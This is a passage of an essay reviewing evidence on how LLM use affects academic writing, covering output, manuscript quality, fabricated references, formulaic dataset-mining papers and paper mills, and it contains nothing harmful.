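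*The Polite Liar* overstates its case. Raters mark down errors they notice, and developers also train models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. But no program can check whether hospitals should respect a refusal, and raters may prefer the answer that sounds more humane. This makes the charge more plausible for machine-written ethics than for proofs.

Indifference to truth doesn't imply unreliability either. A thermometer is indifferent to truth but usually right. In the title of a 2026 reply to a critic in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Rico Hauswald asks why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". If there were, the charge that LLMs are indifferent to truth would no longer be a reason to doubt what they write, though it could still be a reason to deny that they mean it.

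*Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that Frankfurt's definition covers only statements that are supposed to be true, so an insincere apology falls outside it. That exception is little use here, because an ethics paper consists largely of statements that are supposed to be true. The article also mentions G. A. Cohen's rival definition, which looks at the content of a text instead of the intention behind it. Cohen's definition would classify Ruth's and Paul's papers the same way, while under Frankfurt's only Paul's could be bullshit. Frankfurt's definition applies to Paul even if an LLM is merely a tool that can't be indifferent to anything, because Paul presents its output as his considered view without caring whether it is true.

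### Writing as a way of thinking

Ruth knows more about consent and dementia after a year of writing, while Paul has learned nothing. Many scholars say they don't know what their view is until they have tried to put it into sentences. Earp and colleagues describe how an LLM might interfere with this. An author gives it fragments of an argument, gets back a fluent paragraph and thinks, "That's what we were trying to say." That may be true, but the author might have arrived at a different argument if they had kept struggling with the wording, and after reading the paragraph they can no longer find out.

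*The Epistemic Downside of Using LLM-Based Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2025) reviews the evidence, which comes mostly from students and surveys. Kosmyna and colleagues had people write essays with an LLM, with a search engine or unaided. The LLM group felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting them accurately. In a randomised trial by Barcaui, undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT remembered less of what they had studied. Bastani and colleagues found that high school students did better in mathematics with access to GPT-4, but once they lost it, did worse than students who had never had it.

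These experiments give some support to the idea that people learn less from work they hand to an LLM. The surveys add little. Gerlich found that frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking, but people who dislike thinking hard may be more likely to use AI. None of this shows what happens to scholars. A student writing an assigned essay is new to the subject, whereas Ruth might do most of her thinking in seminars and notes before she drafts anything. She might also think harder if she asked an LLM to attack her argument.

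The loss probably depends on which part of the writing an author gives up. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre discusses the proposal that LLMs could write literature reviews and leave people free for more creative work. That assumes reviewing the literature isn't creative. When Daily Nous presented an AI tool for finding and summarising philosophy, many commenters objected that searching and reading are part of doing philosophy, according to ChatGPT's summary of the discussion in Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers’ Discussion of AI*. Reading old court rulings for the review, for example, may be what first makes Ruth doubt that a signature at 50 can bind a person at 80.

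A more direct test would be to give scholars the same findings and sources, have half draft a paper themselves and half revise an LLM's draft, and then ask them all to explain and defend their papers without notes. If those who revised an LLM's draft did just as well, the case for writing one's own sentences would be much weaker.

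## Whether AI-assisted manuscripts are worse

Editors and referees rate manuscripts written mostly by LLMs as worse than others, at least in management research and machine learning. Lightly assisted manuscripts seem to do about as well as unassisted ones. These findings come from studies that compare authors who chose how much to use an LLM, so they are better evidence about the papers that journals now receive than about how using an LLM changes a particular author's work.

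### How much more LLM users post

For *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, 221,000 from the biology server bioRxiv, and 676,000 from SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. They used Liang and colleagues' word-frequency method to estimate the LLM-written share of each abstract posted after ChatGPT's release, and counted a paper as LLM-assisted if that share exceeded 10%.

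They dated an author's adoption of LLMs to the month of the author's first flagged paper and assumed that the author kept using them. The comparison group was authors with no flagged papers, each given a randomly chosen start month. Everyone in both groups had posted at least four papers between 2018 and 2021. The analysis controlled for each author's usual output and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. It excluded the month of adoption, when the author had by definition posted something, and papers in the core areas of AI research, which was growing quickly anyway.

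Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, relative to the comparison group. On arXiv this was about 0.8 extra papers a year, for authors who had averaged 2.4. The estimates for particular groups ranged from 23.7%, for arXiv authors at institutions in English-speaking countries whose names software classed as white, to 89.3%, for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. This pattern makes sense if LLMs save the most time for people who find it hardest to write in English. The group figures are rough, partly because the analysis treated everyone with the same name on arXiv or bioRxiv as one author.

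### A rise that random flags can produce

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this way of dating adoption can by itself create an apparent rise in output. Suppose a detector flags 20% of papers at random, and an author posts one paper a month on average. Months before the first flagged paper contain only unflagged papers, so if papers arrive at random, these months average 0.8 papers. Later months can also contain flagged papers, so they average 1. Output seems to rise by 25%, although the author's habits haven't changed.

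The same thing happened with real arXiv data. Renault and colleagues reconstructed the original analysis and found an average rise of about 43%. They found a rise of about 35% when they instead flagged between 10% and 30% of papers at random, and about 45% when they flagged abstracts that contained an ordinary word such as *data* or *paper*. When they used the LLM detector on a period before ChatGPT existed, they still found a rise of about 12%.

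Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that the problem is real but too small to explain the whole rise. Its size depends on the share of papers the detector flags, so they repeated the random test at their own detector's rate of about 15%. Output after adoption was still about 13% higher with the real detector than with random flags.

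They also tried methods that avoid the problem. In one, they used papers from 2023 to identify LLM users, then compared those users' output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17%, or 25% with a stricter definition of LLM use. This comparison has no control group, so it may include growth unrelated to LLMs. Another method added future adopters to the control group and gave a rise of 7%, which they consider a lower bound. Neither method found a rise in data from before ChatGPT.

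So LLM users probably did increase their output, but by less than the first estimates suggested. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that LLMs caused the increase. The causation could run the other way, because someone with three finished projects to write up has more reason to try an LLM than someone with none.

The estimated differences between groups may also be too large. Under Renault and colleagues' assumptions, randomly flagging 10% of papers creates an apparent rise of 11%, and randomly flagging 30% creates one of 43%. A detector will presumably flag more papers from countries where more authors use an LLM to help them write in English, so part of those countries' larger gain could come from how the study dated adoption.

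### When complex prose became a bad sign

The reply deals only with output. To measure quality, Kusumegi and colleagues checked whether each preprint posted since January 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. They compared this with the complexity of its abstract, which they calculated as

1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835.

This is the Flesch Reading Ease score, a common measure of readability, with its sign reversed.

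Among papers without signs of LLM use, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to have been published, but among LLM-assisted papers they were less likely. The researchers found this reversal on all three servers and in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They saw the same pattern with promotional language.

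Complex prose used to be weak evidence that an author had mastered a subject. Now that an LLM can produce it for any paper, we would expect it to stop being evidence of anything, but it is less clear why it should become a bad sign. This may be because LLMs tend to make prose more complex, so the most complex LLM-assisted abstracts are often the ones an LLM changed most. Authors who leave most of the writing to an LLM may have weaker results to report.

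Publication by June 2024 is a crude measure of quality. A preprint from that spring had only a few months to get through peer review, and a paper in a journal that accepts nearly everything counted as much as one in *Nature*. Adjusting for each preprint's field and month made little difference to the results, but that helps only with the unequal time for review. We also can't tell from the reversal whether LLM-assisted papers are worse on average.

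In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) examined ratings of papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and 2025. In reviews without signs of LLM use, papers with substantial LLM text averaged 4.15 and other papers 5.12. (In 2024 a rating of 3 meant "reject" and 6 meant marginally good enough to accept.) Referees gave the LLM-assisted papers lower marks for soundness and contribution, so they were probably not just reacting to the style. These papers also got lower marks for presentation, which an LLM ought to improve. Sharma and colleagues warn that less experienced authors may both use LLMs more and write weaker papers for other reasons.

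### Submissions to a management journal

Most journals don't reveal what they reject, but Gartenberg and colleagues edit *Organization Science* and could study all 6,957 first submissions it received from January 2021 to February 2026. They used Pangram to score the abstracts for AI writing. In a sample of 230 manuscripts, they also scored the main sections and found that papers with heavily AI-written abstracts usually had high scores throughout. Individual papers varied a lot, so abstract scores are a reasonable guide to AI use across a large group of papers but a poor one for any single paper.

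The number of submissions with little or no AI text fell after ChatGPT's release, so papers with more AI text account for the whole 42% rise in submissions. Submissions had risen 20% during the pandemic. Abstracts also became harder to read, with average reading ease 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. If the scores followed a bell curve, a typical new abstract would be harder to read than about 90% of the old ones.

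That is a large change in style, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the research. Replacing "use" with "utilization" in an abstract of 100 words lowers its reading ease by more than three points without affecting the findings. The two studies also interpret the same formula in opposite ways. Gartenberg and colleagues treat easier prose as better, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues found that unassisted papers with harder abstracts were more likely to be published. AI-written abstracts also scored better on some of the journal's other measures, with less passive voice, less hedging and more specific detail.

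The editors' decisions are better evidence of quality, because editors and referees consider what a paper contributes as well as how it reads. This table covers first submissions since ChatGPT's release and gives percentages of all manuscripts in each group.

| AI score of abstract | 0–15% | 15–30% | 30–70% | Over 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts | 2,754 | 771 | 717 | 473 |
| Desk rejection | 43.7% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 69.6% |
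| Rejection after review | 40.8% | 40.5% | 31.0% | 17.5% |
| Invitation to revise | 11.9% | 13.1% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| No recorded outcome | 3.5% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 9.7% |

Manuscripts in the 15–30% group did slightly better than those in the lowest group, but the difference in invitations could easily be chance. Heavily AI-written manuscripts, those above 30%, did much worse, mainly because editors rejected so many of them that few reached referees.

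Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors probably didn't recognise the AI text and were judging only quality. That is plausible for 2023, but editors had seen much more AI prose by 2026, and some may have rejected papers partly because of it. Some venues also have official policies of rejecting papers for AI use, and those rejections are not evidence of how good the papers were. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that the position paper track of NeurIPS 2026, another machine learning conference, desk-rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, for substantial AI use.

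### The author or the LLM

Part of the correlation in the table comes from where the authors work. An abstract with the highest AI score was about 27 percentage points more likely to be desk-rejected than an equally readable one with the lowest score. This gap fell to 19 points once the analysis controlled for whether all the authors worked in countries where English is not the main language. The desk-rejection rate for those teams was 32 points higher than for other teams with the same AI score and readability.

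LLMs did not reduce this disadvantage at the desk-review stage, where rejections rose with the AI score by about the same amount for teams from non-English-speaking countries as for other teams. Among papers that reached referees, a high AI score was associated with more rejections only for the other teams. This is weak evidence that LLMs help authors from non-English-speaking countries, because it covers only papers that editors had already judged worth reviewing.

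Much of the remaining gap probably reflects which authors rely on LLMs. In the same-author comparison that Thiel pointed to, AI use had no statistically significant effect on decisions, although readability still had one.

That comparison doesn't show that LLMs are harmless. A non-significant difference can mean that there is no effect, or that too few authors submitted both kinds of manuscript for the study to detect one. Papers by the same author can also differ in ways other than LLM use. An author might write up a strong result with care and leave a weak one to an LLM, which would make the LLM look worse than it is. Or an author might use an LLM only on projects they know well enough to check its work, which would make it look better than it is. An experiment that randomly assigned LLM help would avoid these biases.

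### How many papers a heavy user would need

A low success rate might not deter someone who can write many more papers. Leaving aside manuscripts with no recorded outcome, the journal invited revisions of 329 out of 2,657 low-AI manuscripts, or 12.4%, and of 15 out of 427 manuscripts with scores above 70%, or 3.5%. The ratio is

(329 / 2,657) / (15 / 427) ≈ 3.5.

On these figures, a heavy user has to submit about three and a half times as many papers to expect the same number of invitations. An author who used to submit two papers a year would have to submit seven and, without working longer, cut the time spent on each by more than 70%. Because the calculation rests on only 15 successes, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 2 to 6.

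The calculation also assumes that heavy users would have had a 12.4% success rate without an LLM, which the same-author comparison makes doubtful. If someone's unassisted papers would have had a 5% chance, they would need 1.4 times as many submissions to break even. If LLM use didn't lower their chances at all, every extra submission would be a gain. Authors whose papers were already likely to fail may therefore lose the least by relying on LLMs.

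Authors can also send rejected papers elsewhere. Among manuscripts that *Organization Science* rejected, Gartenberg and colleagues found 1.9% of the heavily AI-written ones published in another journal, compared with 0.8% of those with low scores for AI writing. None of the heavily AI-written ones had reached a selective journal, but that might not matter to an author whose university counts papers in any journal. The 1.9% is only about eight papers, and the researchers could not trace most rejected manuscripts of either kind.

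For the journal, it matters little whether the author or the LLM is to blame. Its editors desk-rejected about 22 heavily AI-written manuscripts for each one that they invited back, compared with fewer than four for low-AI manuscripts. The journal has roughly doubled its number of active senior editors, from about 30 to 60, and increased its deputy editors from six to eleven. (Gartenberg and colleagues also found more AI text in the referee reports.)

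### Schools that count publications

If universities' demand for publications partly explains the extra papers, submissions should have risen most at universities that care most about publication counts. Few universities disclose what they reward, so Gartenberg and colleagues inferred it from how business schools responded to a ranking. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their publications in a list of leading journals, which now has 24 titles, including *Organization Science*. Some schools then began to publish much more in these journals. The researchers matched 48 schools that responded strongly with 48 that had published about as much before 2005 but responded less.

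After ChatGPT's release, monthly submissions per school rose by about 0.10 more at the responsive schools than at the others, or 1.2 a year. Submissions with low AI scores contributed nothing to this difference. About 0.06 of it came from submissions scoring 15–30%, 0.03 from those scoring 30–70% and 0.01 from those scoring above 70%.

This supports the idea that counting publications encourages researchers to use LLMs to submit more, a pressure that Duede and colleagues' model leaves out. It is weaker evidence that counting produces bad papers. More than half of the extra submissions were in the 15–30% group, which did as well as papers with little or no AI text. The extra papers with scores above 70% amount to one per school every six years. That estimate is only weakly significant, and it becomes indistinguishable from zero when schools in mainland China and Hong Kong are excluded.

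Another weakness of the comparison is that schools which expanded their research after 2005 might have kept growing after 2022 for reasons unrelated to rankings or LLMs. Such growth wouldn't easily explain why only AI-assisted submissions rose, unless the growing schools also hired people who were more inclined to use LLMs. Gartenberg and colleagues describe their own measure of incentives as noisy.

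### Evidence of gains in the social sciences

The most favourable evidence comes from Filimonovic and colleagues, who also produced the earlier estimate of a 72% increase in published papers. They followed 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences, and counted peer-reviewed articles rather than preprints. The number of papers rose by 81% in the top 5% of journals and by 71% in other journals. If LLMs had mainly helped people publish weak papers, lower-ranked journals should have had the larger percentage increase.

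They also compared each author's best and worst journals in a given year. For LLM users in 2025, the rank of the best journal was 5% higher than it would otherwise have been, and the rank of the worst was 3% lower. Publishing more tends to widen this range, just as rolling three dice usually gives a higher maximum and a lower minimum than rolling one. With the number of papers held constant, the rank of the best journal was still 2.8% higher, while the change in the worst was too small to distinguish from chance. This is what we would expect if people spent some of the time they save on improving their most promising work, though the improvement is modest.

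The 72% figure may be too high, for a reason similar to the one Renault and colleagues identified. The study counts authors as LLM users if twelve marker words became more common in their titles and abstracts after 2022. An author who published five papers after that date had more chances to use a rare marker word than an author who published one, so higher output could itself put someone in the LLM group. Filimonovic and colleagues tried several other definitions, and the estimates stayed above 50%, but productive authors would probably find most of those definitions easier to meet as well. The results on journal rank depend less on this problem. (They also cite a study by Bao and colleagues in which ChatGPT-assisted preprints attracted more views and downloads, but not more citations or better journals.)

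These gains are compatible with the poor results at *Organization Science*. Editors there more often rejected manuscripts with AI scores above 30%, whereas a few more marker words in an abstract may only mean that an LLM polished it. Filimonovic and colleagues also see only the papers that journals eventually published, so an author could have three papers rejected for each one accepted and still appear in their data as someone who now publishes more.

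None of these studies examines philosophy, history or literature separately. A management paper with clumsy prose may still contain a good dataset, and an economist who lets an LLM rewrite the introduction still has the same regression results. In a philosophy paper, the argument often depends on the exact wording, so the same amount of rewriting could do more harm.

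## What fabricated references, formulaic papers and paper mills show about reliability

Duede and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that LLMs add no errors to the papers they help to write. But LLMs do add some, and invented references are the easiest to count. Other unreliable papers come from authors who search public datasets for trivial correlations, or who buy manuscripts from paper mills, businesses that produce and sell fake or worthless research. Dataset mining and paper mills were growing before ChatGPT, so the question for both is how much worse LLMs have made them.

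### Why LLMs invent references

An LLM produces a reference like any other text, by predicting which words are likely to come next. A famous paper's authors, title and journal appear together so often in the training data that the most likely continuation is usually correct. On an obscure topic, the most likely continuation may be a title that resembles many real ones but doesn't belong to any actual paper. *Comparison of reference management software with new artificial intelligence-based tools* points out that the journal, year and format usually look plausible, so even an expert may not notice the fabrication.

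Early models often fabricated references. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Walters and Wilder had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 LLMs, and even the best fabricated 14% of its citations. The rates were higher for recent and little-known works. An LLM that can search a database makes fewer such errors because it can copy a real record, but *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* reports that all but one of the AI tools tested still returned fabricated references.

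These rates are for unchecked LLM output. Authors who look up their references will remove most of the fabricated ones, so the rate in published papers should be far lower.

### How many papers contain them

Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University audited about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. For each reference with an identifying number, they compared the record under that number with what the paper cited. If the two didn't match, they searched four databases for the cited title and called the reference fabricated if none of them had it (CIDRAP, *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, 2026). They classified 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated, and about 91% of such verdicts were correct. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one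 in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references. Such searches miss some real works because of misprints or gaps in the databases, so the researchers took the pre-LLM failure rate as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central (the biomedical archive that Topaz's team also used), 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. They estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

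The two audits give very different rates of invented references for PubMed Central. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly one invented reference for every 7 papers. Topaz's team found 51 invented references for every 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, or one for every 195. Part of the gap arises because Topaz's team could check only 97 million of 126 million references. The rest had no usable identifying number, and an invented reference is more likely to lack one. But Badalova and Mayr (2026) note in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that both counts could include real works that no database lists. This matters more for Zhao and colleagues, who estimate a total without confirming that any particular reference is fake. The lower figure is probably close to a minimum, and the true rate probably lies between the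 two.

Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates of invented references in the social sciences and computer science. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three major conferences on language technology. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in one computing education conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings. These researchers work with LLMs or teach others to use computers, so ignorance of the technology is unlikely to be the main cause.

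There is no comparable figure for philosophy and history. SSRN includes some humanities papers, but Zhao and colleagues don't report them separately. Their method works poorly where references omit titles, and it would also work poorly for references to letters in an archive.

Careless citing is much older than LLMs. CIDRAP relays an estimate that about one in four references in medical journals contains some error. But citing nonexistent works on this scale is new, and LLMs are almost certainly the main reason. Invented references increased most steeply from mid-2024, and Zhao and colleagues found more of them in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of LLM use. Topaz's team also saw patterns that suggested paper mills, but those mills may well use LLMs too.

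### What an invented reference says about the rest of a paper

Topaz's team found only one or two invented references in 91% of the affected papers. A biologist who ran a careful experiment might have let an LLM add a citation to the introduction, and the results could still be sound. Another paper in the same audit had 18 fabricated references out of 30, which is much harder to interpret charitably. In some literatures, a few papers contain most of the fabricated references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found 13 in 50 survey papers about AI, 11 of them in two papers.

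An invented reference shows that the author didn't read that source. It also raises the suspicion that they didn't read their other sources, which may exist but not support the claims they are cited for. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that such inaccurate or biased citations are the bigger problem, and that nobody can yet detect them well. Invented references are therefore a useful warning sign, but papers could still misreport their sources even if every invented reference were removed.

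Software can help find fabricated references, but not reliably enough to prove misconduct. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33, but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. An automatic check might have stopped the *Journal of Medical Ethics* commentary with the apparently fabricated references, but at that error rate it would also hold up many honest papers until someone checked their references by hand.

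### Mining a dataset for findings

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines around 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle, and anyone can download the results. The 2021–2023 survey has more than 700 variables. A researcher can pick one, such as blood cadmium level, and test whether it correlates with an illness.

Researchers usually report the strength of such a result as a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as statistically significant. So if someone tests 1,000 pairs of unrelated variables, about 50 will look like findings. Each could become a paper, and readers would never hear of the other 950 tests.

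Many findings can be false even if some of the relationships are real. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 pairs are related and the test detects 80% of them. That gives 40 true findings and about 48 false ones (5% of the 950 unrelated pairs), so more than half of the findings are false. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) argues that a finding is less likely to be true when researchers test more relationships and have less reason to expect each one.

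A researcher who reported all 1,000 tests together would have to set a stricter standard for each. When 50 papers report one test each, nobody does this. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, showed how much difference the stricter standard can make. They found 341 papers from 2014 to 2024 that each linked a single NHANES variable to a health condition, and treated the 28 on depression as one set of tests.

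They used the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest. With 28 tests, the result in position *i* passes if its p-value is at most

0.05 × *i* / (28 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28)) ≈ 0.05 × *i* / 110,

or if a weaker result passes. The 14th strongest result, for example, needs a p-value of about 0.006 instead of 0.05. Only 13 of the 28 associations survived. Most of the others had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, which is where many results end up when people search for anything significant.

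The correction covers only published tests, so even fewer findings should survive if the authors also ran tests that they discarded. Some of the papers left out data, which is reason for suspicion. Two papers linked the same measure of inflammation to diabetes, one using surveys from 2003 to 2018 and the other using those from 2017 to 2020, although data were available for 1999 to 2020. Someone who can choose the years, age group and sex has many chances to find a significant result.

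A finding can pass the correction and still be unimportant. In a large survey, many pairs of variables really are correlated, often because both depend on income or age. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) describes three NHANES papers that linked low vitamin D to depression. A more careful analysis of NHANES data found that the link disappeared after accounting for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food. The three papers may therefore have misled readers even if their calculations were correct.

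### Half the papers on nine datasets

Suchak and colleagues found about four of these one-variable papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 up to October 9. Many of the papers did not test a new pair of variable and outcome. Maupin and colleagues identified 411 NHANES papers that shared both their variable and their outcome with at least one other. These papers covered only 156 distinct pairs, so at least 255 repeated an existing idea or one that somebody else was submitting at about the same time. Six papers in a single year reported on the link between the same diet-and-lifestyle score and chronic kidney disease. The number of redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

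In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) looked for similar surges in papers using 36 health datasets. They used publication counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast how many papers would use each dataset in the next three years. In 2025, the counts for nine datasets exceeded the upper limit of the forecast's 95% range. Together, these nine accounted for 23,005 papers, which was 11,577 more than forecast, or about double.

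Luck cannot explain why nine datasets exceeded the limit. The researchers dropped five datasets, mostly because they had too few papers, and chance alone would push about one of the remaining 31 above the limit. But the excess papers are not necessarily bad. UK Biobank, one of the nine, released new data during this period, which would attract good researchers as well as opportunists. The titles are better evidence that people were following a template. Among papers on CDC WONDER, a US public health database, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. In genomics, which the researchers used for comparison, no title word gained more than 2.5 percentage points.

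The excess over the forecast, half of the papers, is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many would not exist if the earlier trend had continued, but an uncertain estimate of how many are worthless.

This kind of mining needs a large, free dataset and a standard statistical test, so it has no close equivalent in philosophy or literary studies. The nearest thing is probably the safe paper that Metcalf describes, which adds one more condition to an existing debate, but nobody can apply a false-discovery correction to such papers.

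### Paper mills

A paper mill sells manuscripts, or places on their author lists, to researchers who need publications. Mills have employed people with PhDs to prepare the articles and now also use AI, according to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*. They have probably reused templates to work quickly, changing the gene or cancer type from one paper to the next. After buying another publisher, Hindawi, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers over two years and closed 19 journals.

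In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained BERT, a language model much smaller than those behind chatbots, to recognise paper mill templates. They used titles and abstracts from cancer papers that journals had retracted as suspected mill products, and from an equal number of papers they presumed genuine. On papers it hadn't seen, the model flagged 87% of the suspected mill papers. It wrongly flagged 4% of the presumed genuine ones in one test and 1% in another. They then ran it on 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245, or 9.9%.

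To see how many of these flags may be wrong, suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 cancer papers come from mills. The model flags 87 of them. At a 4% error rate it also flags 36 of the 900 genuine papers, so 36 of the 123 flags, or 29%, are false. At a 1% error rate, only 9 of 96 are. One can also work backwards from the flags to the true share of mill papers, *p*. If *f* is the rate of false flags, then

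0.099 = 0.87*p* + *f*(1 − *p*),

which gives a share of about 7% if *f* is 4% and about 10% if *f* is 1%. Either is well above an earlier estimate of 3% for biology and medicine as a whole.

These calculations depend on error rates measured on unusual papers. To avoid including undetected mill papers among the genuine ones, Scancar and colleagues chose genuine papers mainly from four leading journals and from Nordic and Taiwanese researchers. The tests therefore give little evidence of how often the model wrongly flags an ordinary, honest paper from a Chinese hospital, and it flagged 36% of all Chinese cancer papers. The researchers take some reassurance from the fact that 90% of the mill papers it missed were Chinese, since a model that only reacted to Chinese authors' style should have caught those. But Chinese papers made up 47% of the test set, and about half of that set consisted of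 presumed genuine papers, few of them Chinese. Roughly nine in ten of the mill papers must therefore have been Chinese, so the model missed Chinese mill papers at about the same rate as others.

Reese Richardson, Luís Amaral and colleagues at Northwestern University studied organised fraud across the sciences in a 2025 paper in *PNAS*. They found that the number of suspicious papers appearing each year doubled every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for papers in general, according to Oman Observer's *Fraudulent scientific papers are rapidly increasing* (2025). At those rates, the yearly number of suspicious papers grows sixteenfold in six years, while the number of papers in general grows by about a third. In Chemistry World's *Uncovering the fraudsters and their schemes responsible for polluting the scientific literature*, Richardson says that more than half of new studies could be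 fraudulent within a decade.

That prediction assumes continued growth, but in cancer research the number of flagged papers fell slightly after 2022. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers may be fighting back, that PubMed may not yet list all the recent papers, or that mills may have changed their templates since LLMs arrived. If mills have changed their templates, a model trained on the old ones will miss more of their output each year. Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, reports that the Northwestern team also looked for implausible links between authors and editors. Such links should be harder to disguise, because rewording a paper doesn't change who handled it.

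### Did AI cause this?

LLMs did not create paper mills or formulaic papers. The share of cancer papers that were flagged rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. It peaked in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. The number of one-variable NHANES papers had also grown about eightfold by 2022. Free tools could already download the survey data automatically, so people could produce many papers from one template without an LLM.

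The surges that Spick and colleagues found also began at different times. Papers on NHANES rose above their earlier trend in 2023, those on a US database of drug side effects did so in 2024, and the largest jump for CDC WONDER came in 2025. People seem to have found a formula that worked and applied it to one dataset after another. If access to LLMs fully explained the surges, they would probably have begun at about the same time.

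LLMs do make the recipe easier to repeat. Journals use software to compare submissions with published text, which used to make it risky to sell the same paper twice. Maupin and colleagues tested whether LLMs could get around this check by having them rewrite published NHANES papers with a different group of participants and altered numbers. They produced three fake papers, each in about two hours. In a leading plagiarism checker, no single source matched more than 5% of any paper, a level that would not normally worry an editor. The test was small, but it shows that the method can work.

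Spick and colleagues say they can't distinguish an organised mill from many individuals who each use an LLM. The distinction affects the remedy, because investigators can expose a mill's network, but doctors acting separately to advance their careers may have no network to expose.

The contribution of LLMs is perhaps clearest in letters to journals, which require no data. *The crisis of manufactured scholarship* cites a 376% increase, after LLMs became popular, in the number of authors who published ten or more letters in their first year of writing them. In *Generative AI, Academic Deepfakes, and Epistemic Pollution*, Acquier and Cossey (2025) worry about "academic deepfakes", works that imitate scholarship convincingly enough to mislead. Their example is a pseudo-scientific article that lists Grok 3, an LLM from xAI, as a co-author. They argue that LLMs make such imitations easier to produce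 and harder to detect, especially on politically sensitive subjects, where people have reasons to want a scholarly-looking source that agrees with them.

### Who relies on these papers

Other researchers cite these worthless papers, so the harm goes beyond wasting referees' time. In Maupin and colleagues' vitamin D example, the three weak papers had 30 citations between them and the more careful analysis had 2. Lacsina, in *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge*, relays a report in *Nature* that suspected mill papers on cancer attract significantly more citations than legitimate ones. Some of these citations may be worthless too, because mills often cite their own papers. Citation counts therefore probably exaggerate how many honest researchers were misled, but they also make the papers look important to newcomers to the field.

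Doctors often rely on systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a question and may pool their results. Redundant papers can badly distort these reviews. If a reviewer pools six analyses of the same NHANES participants as independent studies, the margin of error will be about 2.4 times too small (the square root of six), although the six papers contain hardly more information than one. The GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) warns that literature searches will pick up formulaic papers because they have passed peer review. It advises reviewers to be suspicious of formulaic titles, implausibly large effects and analyses not registered in advance.

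Bad papers can make up a large part of the evidence. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reviewed 608 animal studies of early brain injury after a type of bleeding around the brain, and found 243 (40%) to be problematic. Image problems can come from error or from fraud without any AI, so this is evidence of how badly a review can be contaminated, not of what LLMs have done. A literature review in philosophy doesn't pool numbers, so it can't go wrong in quite this way, but a reader may still take many papers on one side as a sign that it is right.

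Journals retract few of these papers. In the cancer literature that Scancar and colleagues screened, the Retraction Watch database listed 2,270 papers retracted for suspected mill involvement by June 2025. If mills produced 7% to 10% of that literature, journals had retracted roughly one in a hundred mill papers. Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers with invented references when Topaz's team finished its audit in February 2026. Many of those papers were only a few months old, so that share will probably fall.

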